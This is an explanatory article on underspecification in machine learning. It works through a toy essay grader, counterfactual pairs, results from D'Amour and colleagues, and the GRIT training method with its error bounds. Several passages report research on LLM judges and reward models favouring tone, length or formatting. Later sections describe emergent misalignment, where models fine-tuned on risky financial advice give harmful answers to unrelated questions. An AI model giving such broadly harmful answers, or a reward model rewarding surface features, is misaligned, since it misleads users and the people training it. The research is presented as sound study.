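# Underspecification and the limits of learning invariance from chosen variations

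## Factors, spurious correlations and counterfactual pairs

A predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a written answer, and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pass". A training procedure searches a large family of functions for one that makes few errors on labelled examples. Developers then test it on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. A predictor can pass that test for reasons that do not carry over to other inputs. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can score well by telling pasture from desert. It then mislabels a cow on a beach.

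Another classifier might use the shape of the animal. If it scores just as well on the held-out photographs, the test gives no basis for choosing between the two, and which one the developers get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data, and they show that such predictors can behave very differently elsewhere. They compare the situation to a system of linear equations with too few independent equations. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions. Repeating it doesn't narrow them down, but adding x − y = 2 leaves only x = 6 and y = 4. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when unlimited data of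 a given kind would determine it uniquely, apart from stated, harmless ambiguities such as which of two unknowns is called x.

### Core and spurious factors

A factor is a property of the input that can vary, such as an animal's shape, the colour of the ground or the length of an essay. A core factor is one that the label should depend on. A spurious factor predicts the label in the training data but should not influence the prediction.

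Whoever sets the task decides which features should matter. A 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, gives the example of classifying photographs of land birds and water birds. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but it is core if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the bird is the distraction. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. They leave it to the analyst to decide, for example, whether a model should use a film's genre to predict what a reviewer thought of it.

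Other definitions depend less on the analyst. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) defines a factor as spuriously correlated with a label if changing the factor would not change whether the label applies: "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull". Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The causal test and the stability test can give different results. Water birds will probably go on living near water, so the stability test alone gives little reason to ignore the background, but the causal test still gives a reason to ignore it.

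The origin of a correlation affects whether more data will remove it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like the one between water birds and water, from correlations that come from sampling, as when every water-bird photograph happens to carry a photographer's signature. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water. On this account, a correlation's strength doesn't determine whether it is spurious, and even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

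### A grader with three factors

Suppose a school trains a predictor to grade written answers as pass or fail. Three binary factors describe each answer: whether it is correct, whether it is long, and whether its tone is confident. Only correctness should affect the grade, but in the training data the three factors always agree. Strong students wrote correct, long, confident answers, and weak students wrote wrong, short, hesitant ones. If we write the factors in the order correctness, length, tone, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, every training answer is either (1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0).

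| Correct | Long | Confident | In the training data? | Intended grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | pass |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | pass |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | pass |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | fail |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | fail |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | fail |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | fail |

A grader that uses only length gets every training answer right, as does one that uses only tone, and so do many other rules. Held-out answers from the same school do not help tell these rules apart, because they fall in the same two rows.

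The perfect agreement is artificial, but graders of this sort exist. Developers use language models to judge other models' answers. They also train reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can steer it towards high-scoring ones. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested something close to the tone factor. They had seven language models score pairs of answers to interview questions drawn from a set of 100. The answers in each pair had the same content, but only one used hedges such as "I think". On a five-point rubric, the confident versions averaged 3.276 and the hedged versions 2.610, about a fifth lower.

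Newer judges still respond to features that should not affect their verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed judges two answers, one known to be better, and then altered something irrelevant to the verdict. Their judges included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may not be due to tone, because the two answers already differed in clarity and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. Padding also affected both older and newer language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, favored padded answers, while the 2026 language models marked them down.

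### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how much a predictor's output changes when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. For an answer with correctness c, length l and tone t, the grader's output is f(c, l, t), which is 1 for pass and 0 for fail. Its reliance on length is f(c, 1, t) − f(c, 0, t). Reliance on one factor can depend on the values of the others. For example, a grader that passes only answers that are correct and confident has a reliance on tone of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

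Correlation is a poor measure of reliance. In the school's data, the grade correlates perfectly with length even for a grader that ignores length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reject simple correlation analysis because it can mix several features together, and they measure reliance by rewriting answers instead. The language models and reward models they tested chose the version with list formatting in 89.5% of cases. This strong reliance is not obviously a fault, because people mostly liked the lists too. The reward models went against the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for vague or jargon-heavy rewrites.

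A correlation can also suggest that a model relies on a feature when it may not. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models grade answers to 24 examination questions against the scoring standard extracted for each question. Length and score correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 within a question, but a comparison across writers showed no scoring advantage for length. Presumably the longer answers to a given question also tended to cover more of the required content.

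Without editing anything, an analyst can look for examples in which the factors disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, picks out training examples that contain a suspect cue but have a label that contradicts it. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label on these examples more often than it does when the cue is absent, the method flags the cue as a possible shortcut. This screen can't be used on the three-factor grader, because the school has no long answers that failed.

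Data from other environments might supply them. An environment is a data source or condition with its own distribution of factors, such as a particular school, year or country. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one set of photographs in which 80% of the cows stand on grass and another in which 90% do. The difference is a hint that grass is not part of being a cow.

An intervention changes the mechanism that sets one or more factors and leaves the others unchanged. In a small model of theirs, a variable X₁ affects the label Y, which affects another variable X₂. Replacing the rule for X₂ with "always one million" leaves X₁ and Y unchanged but ruins any predictor of Y that put weight on X₂. A strict word limit at the school would be an intervention on length, as long as it did not also change what the students get right or how they sound.

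### Two kinds of counterfactual pair

Environments and interventions change whole datasets, whereas a counterfactual pair consists of two individual examples that are meant to differ only in one or more chosen factors. Veitch and colleagues write the two examples as X(z) and X(z′), the input as it would have been with the factor Z set to z or to z′ and all else fixed. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to Z if it gives the same output for both examples, for any z and z′.

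A label-preserving pair varies a spurious factor and keeps the label. For example, a designer shortens a correct, long, confident answer, keeping it correct and confident, and labels both versions "pass". The pair is meant to teach the model to ignore length. Such pairs can also be used only for testing, as when Veitch and colleagues change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and check that a sentiment classifier's prediction stays the same.

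A label-flipping pair varies a core factor so that the label changes. The designer adds an error to the long, confident answer, keeps its length and tone, and labels the new version "fail". This pair is meant to make the model sensitive to correctness. Kaushik and colleagues collected such pairs by asking crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, not much better than chance. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of originals and 92.0% of revised reviews correctly.

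Reward models can learn from both kinds of pair at once. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve or degrade an answer on one core factor, such as factuality, and labelled the better version as preferred. To teach indifference, they attached two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither was useful, and labelled the pair a tie. The choice of label affects what the model learns. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on pairs in which the inflated version was labelled as worse, which pushes a model to penalise padding or jargon rather than just ignore them.

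A pair's difference vector is one member minus the other, in the space of inputs or features. For the shortened answer above, it is (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0), which changes only length. The coverage of a training set is the set of factors, or combinations of factors, that its variations change. A training set with only this kind of pair covers length but not tone.

Counterfactual pairs of real text seldom differ in only one attribute. Making an explanation clearer often makes it longer, for example, and Srivastava and colleagues accept that some spurious attributes will change along with the core one. Bharadwaj and colleagues try to cancel the quirks of machine rewriting by rewriting twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns of a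 worse problem, that the edits may introduce new spurious correlations. If editors who have to avoid negation all use the same substitute phrase, that phrase will then predict the label.

### What the training may leave open

Even flawless pairs vary only what the designer thought to vary. Label-flipping edits already hint at the difficulty, because a text usually has several core factors and an editor in a hurry changes the obvious ones. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) derives and then observes an incomplete correction in such cases. The question of what training on chosen variations settles about the model's treatment of everything else can concern the predictor's outputs, the features it relies on or the hidden factors behind the data, and an answer for one need not hold for the others.

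The training data determine the outputs on new inputs only when every predictor that fits the data gives the same outputs on those inputs. For example, two graders can agree on every answer in the school's data and still give opposite grades to a correct answer that is short and hesitant.

Which features a predictor relies on is a separate question. Its outputs on all eight combinations would determine this, since reliance is a difference between outputs, but real inputs may never include all eight. If every long answer that reaches the school is confident and every short one is hesitant, a length grader and a tone grader will give identical grades while relying on different features. Their grades will differ once someone coaches the hesitant students to sound confident. Looking inside the predictor does not necessarily help either. Arjovsky and colleagues treat a predictor as a representation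 of the input followed by a classifier, and point out that any reversible transformation of the representation can be paired with a classifier that undoes it, so the internal features change while the outputs stay exactly the same.

A grader receives text, and someone who wants to recover the three hidden factors from it may find that more than one set fits. For example, two bits can record an answer's length and tone, or its length and whether "tone matches length" (long and confident, or short and hesitant). Swapping the names of the factors, or writing 0 for long and 1 for short, would be harmless. Replacing tone with "tone matches length" matters because it alters what counts as changing one thing at a time. Lengthening an answer while keeping "tone matches length" fixed means changing its tone as well. A grader that goes by correctness alone is the same function under either description,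 so the predictor can be unique even when the factors are not. The factors can also be known without making the predictor unique. The school's table lists them exactly, and a grader that goes by length still fits the data.

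## Why many predictors fit the same data equally well

The three-factor grader is small enough that we can count every rule it might learn. A rule passes or fails each of the eight combinations of correctness, length and tone, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The school's answers cover only two combinations. A rule that fits them must pass (1, 1, 1) and fail (0, 0, 0), but it can grade the other six either way. That leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit perfectly, and only one of them is the intended rule.

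For any combination missing from the data, such as a correct answer that is short and hesitant, 32 of the 64 rules that fit would pass it and 32 would fail it, so a vote among them would be a tie. A thousand more answers like the ones the school already has would eliminate none of the rules, whereas one labelled answer from a new combination would eliminate half. In general, with n binary factors and m combinations in the training data, 2^(2ⁿ − m) rules fit, so ten factors and two observed combinations leave 2¹⁰²².

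A developer can cut the 64 rules to 18 by assuming that an answer never gets a lower grade for being correct, long or confident, but the length-only grader is still among the 18.

### Weights that can move freely

Most predictors compute a score instead of looking up a combination in a table. Suppose the grader's score is w₁c + w₂l + w₃t, where c, l and t are correctness, length and tone, and the score should be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A wrong, short, hesitant answer scores 0 whatever the weights are. A correct, long, confident answer scores w₁ + w₂ + w₃, so the weights fit the data whenever they sum to 1. This is one equation in three unknowns, so it has a two-dimensional family of solutions. The weights (1, 0, 0) give the intended grader, and (0, 1, 0) gives one that grades by length alone. The weights (2, −1, 0) also fit, although they penalise length. A linear grader's reliance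 on a factor equals that factor's weight, so the school's data are compatible with any degree of reliance on length.

The same argument works for any linear predictor. Let w be weights that fit every training input xᵢ, and call v a free direction if v · xᵢ = 0 for all of them. Then (w + av) · xᵢ = w · xᵢ for every number a, so moving the weights along v changes no training prediction. For the grader, v could be (0, 1, −1), which moves weight from tone to length and changes the prediction only for answers whose length and tone differ. On a new input x, the prediction changes by a(v · x), so the data determine the prediction only if v · x = 0 for every free direction v. This is true exactly when x is a weighted sum of training inputs. With d weights and r linearly independent training inputs, the free directions form a space of d − r dimensions, which for the grader is 3 − 1 = 2.

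Real features seldom match perfectly, but a near match causes much the same problem, because moving along v then changes the training predictions only slightly. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from medical genomics, where linear models predict a trait from a person's genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that analysts group them into clusters and keep only one from each. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so results on the British group were almost no help in choosing a predictor for the non-British group.

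Nonlinear models can have the same problem. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.4 and D = 5 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.3 and D = 10. Yet in the model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated early case counts from this model and found fits that matched them equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

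### Underspecification and structural mismatch

D'Amour and colleagues apply the term "underspecified" to a whole pipeline, which consists of the training data, the family of functions, the training procedure and the held-out test. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors whose expected error on the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable, even if their scores are not identical.

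"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and deployment. Its example of a mismatch is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors make around suspicious lesions. The marks record a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that is not in the photograph, so a classifier that ignores the ink is somewhat less accurate on held-out photographs. Any procedure that minimises error on such photographs therefore favours classifiers that use the ink. These classifiers then fail in deployment, where they are supposed to assess lesions that no doctor has marked yet.

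In an underspecified problem, by contrast, removing the shortcut need not reduce accuracy, because a predictor without it scores just as well. D'Amour and colleagues saw signs of this in a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The model relied on the time of day, but a version trained without timestamps did equally well on held-out patients. The school's grader is underspecified because correctness alone predicts every grade. If teachers had passed some wrong answers for being long, the mismatch would be structural, since length would then help predict the grades.

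To detect underspecification, the team retrained the same model many times and changed only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. They checked that the copies scored almost the same on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular reliance or weakness. If a structural mismatch alone caused the failures, the copies should all fail in the same way.

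Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the clean photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance more directly in language models. They pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times on the same text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by occupation, with enough information to resolve it without gender stereotypes. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the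 real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type. Models that shared a pretraining run also tended to resemble one another, so fine-tuning hadn't erased the differences between the runs.

### Putting a number on it

D'Amour and colleagues leave open how many predictors count as "many". Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a measure for binary classification. Let H be the set of all models that a given architecture can represent. Within H, take the largest subset H′ whose members meet three conditions:

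- each has a training error below a small threshold;
- each has a validation error below a small threshold;
- any two of them give different labels, with probability close to 1, to an input drawn from outside the training distribution.

The degree of underspecification is the ratio vol(H′)/vol(H). It uses volumes rather than counts of models because a network's parameters vary continuously, so there are infinitely many models.

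The condition on disagreement is too strict if read literally. At least two of any three binary predictions for the same input must match, so three models can't all disagree with one another almost everywhere, and H′ could hold at most two distinct predictors. Even the correctness grader and the length grader would not qualify as a pair, since they disagree on only four of the six unseen combinations. A lower threshold would work better. In practice, Teney and colleagues train several models under a penalty that forces them to differ, and treat the number that still fit the data as a sign of how underspecified the task is.

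Statisticians noticed long ago that many models can fit the same data equally well. In 2001 Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The term "Rashomon set" now usually means all the models in a family whose error is below a chosen threshold. Teney and colleagues consider the effect almost synonymous with underspecification, except that it concerns only how well models fit the data at hand, not how they behave on data from elsewhere.

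### What breaks the tie

Training returns only one of the predictors that fit the data equally well, so something besides the data has to select it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defines inductive biases as the factors that lead a learner to favor some solutions over others. Some are deliberate, such as a network design suited to images, but many are side effects of choices that developers made for convenience.

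The linear grader shows how such a choice can decide the result. Suppose all three weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each change is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the only input that isn't all zeros is (1, 1, 1), so the three weights rise together and stop at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the pass mark is one half, this grader passes any answer with at least two of the three properties, so it passes a wrong answer that is long and confident and fails a correct one that is short and hesitant.

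If training starts instead with a weight of 0.6 on length and zero on the others, it again adds the same amount to each weight and stops near (0.13, 0.73, 0.13), which amounts to grading by length alone. Changing the units can also shift the weight toward length. If a long answer is recorded as 10 instead of 1, training from zero produces a grader in which length supplies about 98% of a strong answer's score. All of these graders fit the school's data perfectly.

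In larger models, the relevant choices include the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data representation, which D'Amour and colleagues all list as possible sources of bias. Architecture matters too. They trained the kidney-injury model with three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next, and five seeds for each. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory tests, the drop in performance depended on both the type of unit and the seed.

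Many of these choices favour features that are easy to learn. Teney and colleagues tested this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label perfectly. At test time only one did, and the other three were random. Networks trained in the ordinary way were 99.8% accurate when the handwritten digit was the informative picture and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when it was any of the others. The other pictures were harder to learn from but still learnable. For example, networks reached 92.4% when only the house number indicated the label during training.

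A likely mechanism is that learning the easy feature removes the pressure to learn anything else. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a language model's error drops as soon as it learns one predictive feature, even if it has not learned the deeper ones. Length is presumably much easier to detect in an essay than correctness, so a real grader trained on the school's answers would probably learn length.

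If copies of a model retrained with new seeds differ on a stress test, the problem is underspecified. Agreement doesn't rule out underspecification, because the copies may all have learned the same easy shortcut, as the collage networks did even though the data allowed three other solutions.

Pretraining is another source of bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. The reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships. To rule out differences in training, the researchers trained new reward models from both families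 on the same human preference data with the same settings. The gap between the families narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing.

With more training data, about 100,000 preference comparisons, the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, although those built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Reward models don't usually score single words, so the gap may not be the same size for full answers. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect on longer text: reward models gave slightly higher scores to answers written by the language model they were built on, regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

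How a model receives data can also change what it learns. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models usually generalized more flexibly when the information was in the prompt.

### Do scale and pretraining settle the matter?

The models that D'Amour and colleagues tested are small by current standards, and BERT had only 340 million parameters. Someone might reply that a much larger model, pretrained on a large share of the internet, has already seen short correct answers and confident wrong ones, so the random seed has little effect on its behaviour. This reply combines the claim that large models trained in the same way end up behaving alike with the claim that they converge on the behaviour the developer intended.

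Some good evidence suggests that large models trained from different random seeds behave alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of such models. After an earlier divergence, the larger models grew more similar again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from some outlier runs. But averages over ordinary text can hide disagreement on unusual inputs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions of rare words converged more slowly and less reliably than predictions of common ones.

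Models that perform almost identically on familiar data can differ widely on new data. In a September 2026 speech-recognition experiment, reported in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model containing a two-billion-parameter language model, using six random seeds and 460 hours of clean recorded speech. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the examples and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the original collection had the highest.

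With an eight-billion-parameter version, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. These lower spreads may not be due to the model's size, because Ginjala and colleagues used only three seeds for it rather than six, and fewer runs usually span a narrower range. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37, while adding 500 hours of more varied speech reduced it on most measures. The team could not cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, but the pattern is consistent with the count of 64 rules, where more answers from the same two rows eliminate no further rules.

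The claim that large models converge on the intended behaviour has less support. Some of the evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. Such data fit both a model that gives bad advice only about money and one that gives bad advice about everything. The researchers varied how the learning rate changed during training and looked for runs that fitted the advice equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere, but found none.

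The runs agreed on the broad misbehaviour, which counts against the idea that arbitrary training choices always matter. But this agreement didn't show that the model had learned the narrow lesson. Pretraining seems to have affected how the lesson spread. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the model's answers would be after fine-tuning, using its internal activity on each question before fine-tuning.

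Increasing a model's size does not reliably remove inherited leanings either. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of between one and 70 billion parameters, the gap between the two families in their preference for "Freedom" over "Love" generally grew with size. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked at Tülu 3, a set of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three picked up accidental patterns from that data, such as giving shorter replies in Malay and Indonesian. The patterns were most consistent in the smallest model but still present in the largest. This case may be closer to a structural mismatch than to underspecification. If the replies in those languages really were shorter in the training data, a model that reproduces the pattern predicts held-out data better, so there is no reason to expect a larger model to drop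 it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, encountered the grader's problem with length in a 14-billion-parameter model. Using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, they fine-tuned the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. About 40 safe examples appeared to stop the model's misbehavior, and the second round of risky answers did not bring it back. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so pairs meant to differ in safety also differed in length. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky answers made the model misbehave again.

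## What a counterfactual pair rules out and what it leaves open

A label-preserving pair adds an equation to a problem that has too few of them. Take a linear predictor, whose score for an input x is θᵀx, the sum of the features in x weighted by θ. For the grader, θ is the list of weights (w₁, w₂, w₃). Suppose a designer picks two inputs, x and x′, and requires the same score for both. Then θᵀx = θᵀx′, so θᵀ(x − x′) = 0. Since x − x′ is the pair's difference vector δ, the requirement is

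θᵀδ = 0.

Whatever the two inputs have in common cancels out, so the pair constrains the weights only along δ.

Each additional pair gives another equation, but, as with training inputs, the equation narrows the choice of weights only if it is linearly independent of the earlier ones. If the difference vectors span s of the d dimensions, the weights that satisfy all the equations form a space of d − s dimensions.

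For any direction outside the span of the differences between pair members, some predictor gives both members of every pair the same score but still changes its score when the input moves in that direction. The pairs don't rule out this predictor, though the labelled training data may.

### The grader after training on length pairs

A length pair has δ = (0, 1, 0), so θᵀδ = w₂ and the length weight must be zero. The school's answers still require the three weights to sum to 1, so w₁ + w₃ = 1. The weights (1, 0, 0) give the intended grader, (0, 0, 1) gives one that scores tone alone, and (2, 0, −1) gives one that penalises confidence. All three fit the school's answers and every possible length pair. A single tone pair, with δ = (0, 0, 1), would force w₃ = 0 and leave only the intended grader.

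This assumes that each edit changes exactly one factor. Suppose that shortening an answer also makes it sound hesitant. Then δ = (0, 1, 1), and the pair requires only that w₂ + w₃ = 0. The weights (1, 1, −1) satisfy this because length and tone cancel within the pair, but they give a full score of 1 to a wrong answer that is long and hesitant.

An edit that accidentally changes a core factor does more damage. Suppose shortening an answer removes a necessary step and makes the answer incorrect, but the designer still demands equal scores. Then δ = (1, 1, 0), so w₁ + w₂ = 0. If we add one clean length pair, the equations force w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 1, so the only grader left scores answers only by tone.

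Length pairs constrain the rule less in the Boolean version, where a rule can treat each of the eight combinations separately. Shortening the strong answers and lengthening the weak ones adds two labelled combinations: (1, 0, 1) must pass and (0, 1, 0) must fail. Four combinations remain unlabelled, so the number of rules that fit the labels falls from 64 to 2⁴ = 16. The length-only rule no longer fits, but the tone-only rule still does.

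Twelve of the 16 Boolean rules still use length for some answers. One of them passes a correct but hesitant answer only if it is long. A linear grader can't do that, because its weight on length is the same for every answer, so one clean pair is enough to rule out any use of length. To eliminate the 12 Boolean rules, the designer would need length pairs made from answers whose correctness and tone disagree, and the school has none. Even with those pairs, four rules would still remain, which pass an answer if it is correct, if it is confident, if it is both, or if it is either.

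All of this concerns equal outputs. If a model computes a score, requiring only the same label for both answers constrains it less, because two different scores can fall on the same side of the pass mark.

### Invariance to a named variable

The definition of counterfactual invariance from Veitch and colleagues applies to predictors of any form, not just linear ones. With X(z) again standing for the input with Z set to z, it requires that, with probability 1,

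f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Invariance is defined relative to a particular variable Z, so a predictor that is invariant for one choice of Z may be far from invariant for another. The tone-only grader is invariant to length but not to tone. A grader that passes everyone is invariant to length, tone and correctness.

Developers seldom have both X(z) and X(z′), so they may look for statistical evidence of invariance instead. If length has no effect on the grade, then grade and length should be independent after a suitable adjustment for anything that influences both. But this independence doesn't guarantee that length has no effect. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows this with a two-variable model that we can apply to the grader.

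Suppose nothing influences both length and grade, and 30% of long answers and 30% of short answers fail. Grade and length are then independent. Each answer belongs to one of four types: it passes at either length, fails at either length, passes only if long, or passes only if short. The equal failure rates imply that the last two types are equally common, but not how common they are. Each could make up 0% of the answers, or 30%, in which case 60% of answers would get a different grade at the other length. The observed data would be the same in both cases. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of such independences bounds how often the output would stay the same. A genuine counterfactual pair avoids this problem because it includes both versions of the same answer.

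Fawkes and Evans also question whether useful invariant predictors exist. In a causal model, setting Z also changes everything that Z influences. For discrete variables, they prove that in almost all causal models a predictor is invariant to Z only if it ignores every variable that Z influences. If Z influences every input, the only invariant predictors are constants, like the grader that passes everyone. This seems to be a problem for a text grader meant to be invariant to tone, because a writer's tone affects the words throughout.

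But "almost all" allows exceptions, and their paper contains one. In it, Z either adds 2 to a number or leaves it alone, and the outcome depends on whether the number is odd or even, which Z never changes. Ordinary language may be closer to this exception than to a causal model picked at random, since a writer can usually sound more confident without changing the facts. The linear model has a similar exception built in, because a change of tone moves the input along one direction and a predictor can still use the directions perpendicular to it.

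### Learning from noisy pairs

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method, first called Noisy Counterfactual Matching, on the equation θᵀδ = 0. In its basic form, the method trains only a linear predictor on the list of numbers that a frozen pretrained network produces for each input. The designer supplies ordinary labelled examples and a separate set of counterfactual pairs, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. If the pairs were perfect, the method would minimise the training error subject to θᵀδ = 0 for every pair.

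Real pairs are noisy, so each measured difference is the intended change plus some unwanted variation. If the network produces 512 numbers per photograph, 512 noisy difference vectors will almost always span all 512 dimensions. Imposing every equation exactly would then force all the weights to zero, and the model would make the same prediction for every photograph.

Bai and colleagues avoid this by estimating which directions contain the intended change:

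1. They put the difference vectors side by side in a matrix.
2. They compute its singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the pairs vary along each one.
3. They keep the top r directions and treat the others as noise. This step makes the decomposition "truncated".
4. They train the predictor with θ perpendicular to those r directions. If Q is the matrix whose columns are the directions, the constraint is Qᵀθ = 0.

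Subtracting each input's component along the r directions before training has the same effect as the last step, so a developer can combine the method with most other ways of training a predictor.

A more familiar alternative, prediction consistency, adds a penalty proportional to the average of (θᵀδ)² over the pairs. It discourages weight along every direction in which the pairs differ, including those where they differ only through noise. A stronger penalty therefore suppresses more of the useful information along with the spurious information. The truncated version removes r directions completely and leaves the others unconstrained.

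### The bound on test error

A test input from a new environment differs from its imagined counterpart in a training environment, such as the same bird against one of the training backgrounds, only along spurious directions. If θ is perpendicular to all of those directions, both inputs get the same score. They also have the same label, so the expected error in the new environment equals the expected error in training. If the pairs are clean and their difference vectors are linearly independent, each pair removes one spurious dimension, so making θ perpendicular to every spurious direction requires only as many pairs as there are spurious dimensions.

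Noise weakens the guarantee. For the logistic loss, a standard measure of error in classification, Bai and colleagues prove that any θ satisfying the constraint has

test error ≤ training error + ‖θ‖ × misalignment.

The proof uses the fact that changing a score by some amount changes the logistic loss by at most that amount. The first term on the right is the in-domain error, the error on the distribution that the training data came from. The second is larger when the predictor has large weights, measured by ‖θ‖, and when the removed directions match the spurious ones poorly. The misalignment satisfies

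misalignment² ≤ λ₁ × dist² + λₛ₊₁,

where s is r or the number of spurious dimensions, whichever is smaller. The numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how far test inputs move from their training counterparts along successive spurious directions. The quantity dist is the gap between the top s estimated directions and the true ones, and it is zero when they coincide. If the clean differences span only the spurious directions and the noise is small enough,

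dist ≤ 2‖ε‖ / (σₛ − σₛ₊₁),

where ‖ε‖ is the size of the noise and the σ's are the singular values of the clean differences, which measure how strongly the pairs vary along each direction. Once r reaches the number of spurious dimensions, σₛ₊₁ is zero and the weakest spurious direction sets the denominator. A factor that the pairs barely vary is therefore hard to separate from noise, however strongly they vary the others.

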